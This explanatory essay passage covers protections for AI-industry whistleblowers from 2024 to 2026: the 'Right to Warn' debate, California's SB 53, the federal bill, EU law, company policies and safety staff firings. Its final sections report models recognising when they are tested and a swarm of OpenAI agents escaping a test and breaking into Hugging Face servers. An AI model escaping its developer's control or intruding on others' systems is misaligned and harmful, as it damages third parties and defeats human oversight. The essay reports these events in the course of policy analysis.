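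### Confidential information and trust

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, argued against the letter in more detail. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he joined as an intern in 2017 and was the company's "chief futurist" by May 2026. Achiam agreed that some form of whistleblower protection was necessary and thought the spirit of the letter was sensible. But he wrote that the letter's proposals would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement, and that such disclosures could be "outright dangerous" even when well intentioned. He would have preferred a narrower request, limited to discussing risks without using confidential material.

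He also feared that safety researchers would lose their colleagues' trust. Staff at the leading AI companies had long been free to worry in public about an AI catastrophe, he wrote, and their leaders had supported them. The only limit was that they must not share confidential information. If safety researchers now reserved the right to do so, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the researchers would lose the chance to influence a launch.

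"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration. The signatories limited the fourth principle to concerns about risk, accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and agreed to use an adequate internal process first. But Achiam had found a real gap. The signatories believed no such process existed yet, and until one did, each employee would have to decide alone what the public needed to know. By Saunders's classification, this could even include trade secrets if they were relevant to the concern.

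Saunders treats the fourth principle as a fallback that a company can make unnecessary: "If other processes are fair and responsive, this option should never be used." On this view, the possibility of public disclosure gives companies a reason to build a process that works. Without it, they could set up a hotline and ignore the reports without consequences.

In his defence of the letter, Hilton said he considered OpenAI's Preparedness Framework thorough and well drafted, but pointed out that the teams carrying it out might get too little time to do the work properly. An employee who saw the company break such a commitment would have "no one to turn to but the company itself". Hilton gave OpenAI credit for withdrawing its threat to vested equity, but it could still dismiss employees who broke confidentiality and sue them for damages. Under Achiam's narrower proposal, employees could discuss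 only what was already public, so they could not report that testers had run out of time.

Something close to Hilton's example had just happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. After the letter came out, the Sun Journal reported that testers had squeezed the model's safety evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. GPT-4o was the first major model to which the company could apply the framework. Staff expected it to pass, but they complained that OpenAI had treated its own safety procedure as an afterthought, which the public could learn only from someone inside the company.

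Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, answered Achiam's point about trust from her own experience. Colleagues had invited her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay or stop a launch. They did not want to release something with a serious problem, and they trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply is persuasive about people who object inside the company, but less so about someone who might later take confidential details to a newspaper, which also worried Achiam.

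Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, took a position between the two sides. He thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, although he doubted that companies would manage the third. He rejected the charge of carte blanche but still thought the fourth principle went too far. He thought no company could credibly promise not to retaliate over leaked secrets, and that the standing threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. It seemed highly reasonable to him to ask, at a minimum, that companies not sue people who sound the alarm or blacklist them from the industry, but he found a promise never to dismiss them harder to defend.

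Ideally, Mowshowitz wanted a regulator that could receive confidential information and judge it. Failing that, he would rely on what he called the honour system, under which a person should break the rules in a true emergency and accept the consequences. He gave Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign his exit agreement, as an example of someone who made a personal sacrifice to take a stand.

The risk of losing their jobs or being sued would discourage people from leaking over trivial disagreements, but it would also discourage people with good reasons to leak who could not afford either. The four OpenAI employees who signed the letter anonymously had evidently thought about that risk. Kokotajlo's example is weaker evidence than it appears because, as Mowshowitz noted, he took his stand without revealing confidential information. The kind of regulator Mowshowitz preferred would also meet most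 of Achiam's concerns, but in June 2024 the United States had no regulator with general responsibility for AI safety.

### The missing specifics and the Bing test

Casey Newton, the founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, complained instead that the signatories had very little to report. He said they did not connect their general alarm to their employers' products and decisions, or explain what safe development would look like in practice. He found one specific allegation in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo had told the paper that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

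Newton thought employees should be able to discuss the risks they saw, and he recognised that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. That explanation is plausible, but it is not evidence that the employees had anything serious to disclose. The Bing allegation is a useful test because later reporting has made it possible to check.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021, well ahead of any legal requirement, and had used them for several models, including GPT-4. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarizes the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, reports that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without the board's clearance.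 OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

When the New York Times asked about the allegation, Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. The company later confirmed that they had. In 2023, after stories about the Bing chatbot's strange behaviour, Microsoft had told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". That may accurately describe how the tests began, but it left out that GPT-4 was used there two years later.

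OpenAI's directors were poorly informed too. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about the company, reports that Altman failed to tell them about the unapproved test. He had also told them that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about the Indian test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. It is unclear when he knew, because Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI advised against the test and that its leadership was not told at the time. Hilton told the New Yorker that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored", but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) lists the deployment among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman in 2023.

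Newton was right that the signatories offered few specifics, and one confirmed allegation does not prove their broader claim that companies are racing recklessly. The allegation concerned a skipped review, which does not necessarily harm anyone. But the employees' allegation, which outsiders could not check, was correct, and Microsoft's denial was wrong. The case also supports the letter's doubts about corporate governance, because the joint safety board did not stop the test and OpenAI's directors learned of it by chance.

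The fact that Microsoft had bypassed the review was confidential in Saunders's sense, but nobody could have used it to copy GPT-4. The third principle, which Mowshowitz accepted, therefore covered it, and Kokotajlo would not have needed the fourth to make it public. Achiam preferred a narrower rule that excluded all confidential material, and Kokotajlo would have had to keep the fact to himself under that rule.

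## What protects AI workers who speak out, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 Saunders told the Senate subcommittee that if it wanted insiders to report problems at AI companies, it had to make doing so "safe and easy". He asked for a clear point of contact and for legal protection for employees who blow the whistle. Without a contact, an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw has to guess which agency deals with it and whether anyone there will understand it. He also wanted outside testing before and after a model's release, with the results shared. That would make the public less dependent on employees willing to risk their jobs.

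### SB 1047 and the federal bill

When Saunders testified, California's SB 1047 was waiting for Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take steps to prevent catastrophes, and its whistleblower clauses went further than those California eventually passed. They covered employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have let these people tell the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Anyone who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for an injunction.

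OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied in an open letter that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was a real bill. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, twelve days after Saunders's testimony. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size instead of by how people used them. His objection did not concern the whistleblower clauses.

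U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. The co-sponsors came from both parties and included Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Saunders testify. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 would probably have qualified as a report of a security lapse.

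The permitted recipients of a report include the US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act. An employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Companies could not use a confidentiality agreement to take these rights away.

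Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps. The words "failure to appropriately respond" would require an employee to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and a company could defend itself by pointing to a token response. The remedies do not explicitly mention equity, which OpenAI had used as leverage in its exit agreements. The bill also would not protect staff at outside organisations that test models against the developer, or protect anyone who went to the public, even after every other route had failed.

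The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups urged the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it, but PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it in committee in July 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

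### What California enacted

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, from public information as of January. More developers probably qualify now because of newer models.

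California already protected any employee who reported a breach of the law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53 gives frontier AI developers new legal duties, and an employee who reasonably believes that the company has breached one of them can report it with protection. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

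For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects a smaller group, limited to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the definitions on FindLaw. Early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and companies frequently hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour, so the final version leaves out many people likely to see a problem early.

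Covered employees may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Each month they must update the employee who made the report, and each quarter they must share reports with officers and directors, but not with any whom the report accuses. This channel is close to what Saunders wanted for his imaginary AICorp, except that nobody outside the company receives the report automatically.

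If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. The court can also award legal fees, according to FindLaw's text. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a successful whistleblower could also claim damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing them and predicts expensive litigation over the remedies. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for a violation, a trivial amount for a business with revenue above $500 million.

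### A legal but dangerous release

Suppose a large developer can legally release its next model, but a researcher there believes that the model could help someone make a biological weapon and that the testers had too little time to find out.

A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities is almost certainly covered. A product engineer who happens to hear about the problem probably has no protection, and a contractor on the testing team has none under these clauses. Many jobs fall in between. Saunders studied how models work internally, which helps people assess risk, but it is debatable whether that made him "responsible" for assessing it. The Institute for Law & AI expects that most employees whose work relates to safety are covered, though it says the courts may have to decide.

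Under the statute, the researcher must also have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Help with a biological weapon could qualify, unless the model only repeats information that is already easy to find.

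A researcher who knows only that the testing was rushed will find the threshold harder to meet, because nobody had time to check how dangerous the model is. However, if the company's published plan promised the tests it skipped, the researcher, like any other employee, can report that broken promise without having to estimate deaths. Hilton had described this situation in 2024, when an employee who saw OpenAI neglect its safety framework could report it only to OpenAI. SB 53 has largely closed that gap for large developers, but it does much less about dangers outside its list. A chatbot that led hundreds of vulnerable people to harm themselves, one at a time, would not count as a catastrophic risk, and neither would a huge cyberattack that a person directed a model to carry out.

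SB 53 does not protect workers who talk to reporters. Saunders's imaginary whistleblower, Eve, went to the press after the company ignored her report for 30 days. Under SB 53, she could have gone to the Attorney General with protection, but her employer could still dismiss her for speaking to the newspaper. The Attorney General is the clear point of contact Saunders wanted, but may not be able to act on her report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established responsibility for these risks.

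### New York, Europe and a possible federal override

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers but has no whistleblower clauses. Employees rely instead on the state's general labour law, which also covers contractors and former employees. It protects reports to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to even one person is enough to meet that standard. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay. Someone who fears a legal but dangerous release may therefore be better protected in New York than in California, where most of the large US developers are based.

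The European Union offers the broadest protection. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The directive protects employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The report must concern a breach of the law, but the danger does not have to reach a set number of deaths. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a reckless release may be a breach. If an employer punishes an employee after a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. National law sets the compensation.

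People can report inside the company or to an authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general models, opened an encrypted online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public if an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Eve would therefore normally have to try the authority before calling a reporter. An engineer employed in San Francisco can send information to the AI Office, but will probably find it hard to use European law against an American employer.

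Congress could also override California's protections. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would block some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would block laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, and that it includes its own whistleblower protections. A court might have to decide whether SB 53's whistleblower clauses regulate model development or employment. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

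### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, four months after the "Right to Warn" letter. The policy lets staff report anonymously through a company hotline and forbids retaliation for reports made in good faith. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In summer 2025 it found that OpenAI was the only developer it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the policy, though it did so only after the scandal over its exit agreements.

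Anthropic made narrower public promises in the October 2024 version of its safety policy. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company repeated McCandlish's assurance that it would not use non-disparagement clauses to silence safety concerns. This assurance comes close to the letter's first principle. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and employees may have no way to enforce it.

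| The letter's principle | Law | Company policy |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism, and no loss of vested equity for it | SB 53 bars contracts that block protected reports, but not those that forbid public criticism | OpenAI withdrew most of its clauses in 2024; Anthropic exempted safety concerns |
| Anonymous reports to the board, regulators and independent experts | SB 53 requires an internal channel at large developers; the EU has an official reporting tool | OpenAI has a hotline, but reports do not go automatically to outside experts |
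| Open criticism that protects trade secrets | SB 53 and the federal bill do not protect it | Depends on each company's confidentiality rules |
| No retaliation for going public when other routes fail | EU law protects it for breaches of the AI Act; SB 53 and the federal bill do not | No known promise from any of the five companies |

### Pressure on critics and staff

No retaliation case under SB 53's new clauses appears to have become public. Reports go to officials and managers, so employees could be using the law without anyone outside knowing. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish yearly totals of reports from covered employees, which should give the first indication of how much they use it.

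Whistleblower laws don't protect OpenAI's critics outside the company. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group the Midas Project also received a subpoena, discussed the subpoenas in the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* (2025).

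Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups opposing it. That could justify asking about money from Musk, but it is a weak reason to ask for records of conversations with former employees. Those employees might reasonably have concluded that OpenAI could find out who they had spoken to. Achiam, who had argued against the "Right to Warn" letter, publicly criticised the subpoenas while still working at OpenAI, and wrote that he might be risking his career.

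In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that OpenAI fired her for speaking out.

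OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public on 1 October. A week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees in which they denied misconduct and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI answered that the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no more specific reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

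Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation group where Saunders once worked. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning understandable to people, and said OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

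Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, notes that OpenAI's president had just signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators. The accord was only "morally binding", in President Trump's words. Koch, who campaigns for AI whistleblowers, treats the firings as punishment for sharing information with evaluators. That matches Korbak's and Balesni's accounts but not Wang's. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would show whether either man went beyond his job.

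Even if Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53 might not help him. METR is the kind of independent expert organisation described in the letter's second principle, but the law does not protect disclosures made to it. He would have a stronger claim if he had raised the same concern with a manager and could show that this contributed to his dismissal.

### Two public departures

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post warning that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the post had more than 115 million views. Coxon left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his equity there would vest, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his warning about the race applied to OpenAI too.

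Coxon spoke freely about his fears and about how models behave, saying they now routinely knew when they were being tested. But he did not accuse Anthropic of a particular failure. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried it might cut corners under pressure. A whistleblower law would have done little for him, since he was reporting a judgement about the whole industry rather than a hidden danger at one company.

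*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger's reply suggests that senior staff at Anthropic, at least, can criticise their employer openly. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan Senate safety bill.

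David Robinson, who left OpenAI after three and a half years, had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he called OpenAI's culture "broken" and argued that its habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) reports that he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safeguards. No non-disparagement clause stopped Robinson from criticising the company in a national magazine, but his best-known example was one that outsiders could already examine.

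In November California sued OpenAI over the same break-in, under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping and misusing other organisations' computers. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

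If an OpenAI employee did notice those signs, SB 53 might not have protected them for reporting the danger to the Attorney General. The law lists agents escaping their developer's control as a danger, but a covered employee would have needed reason to believe that the escape could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee could more easily have reported that OpenAI was misleading the public about how closely it monitored its tests, if the misleading statements concerned catastrophic risk. Bonta now accuses the company of misleading the public about that monitoring.
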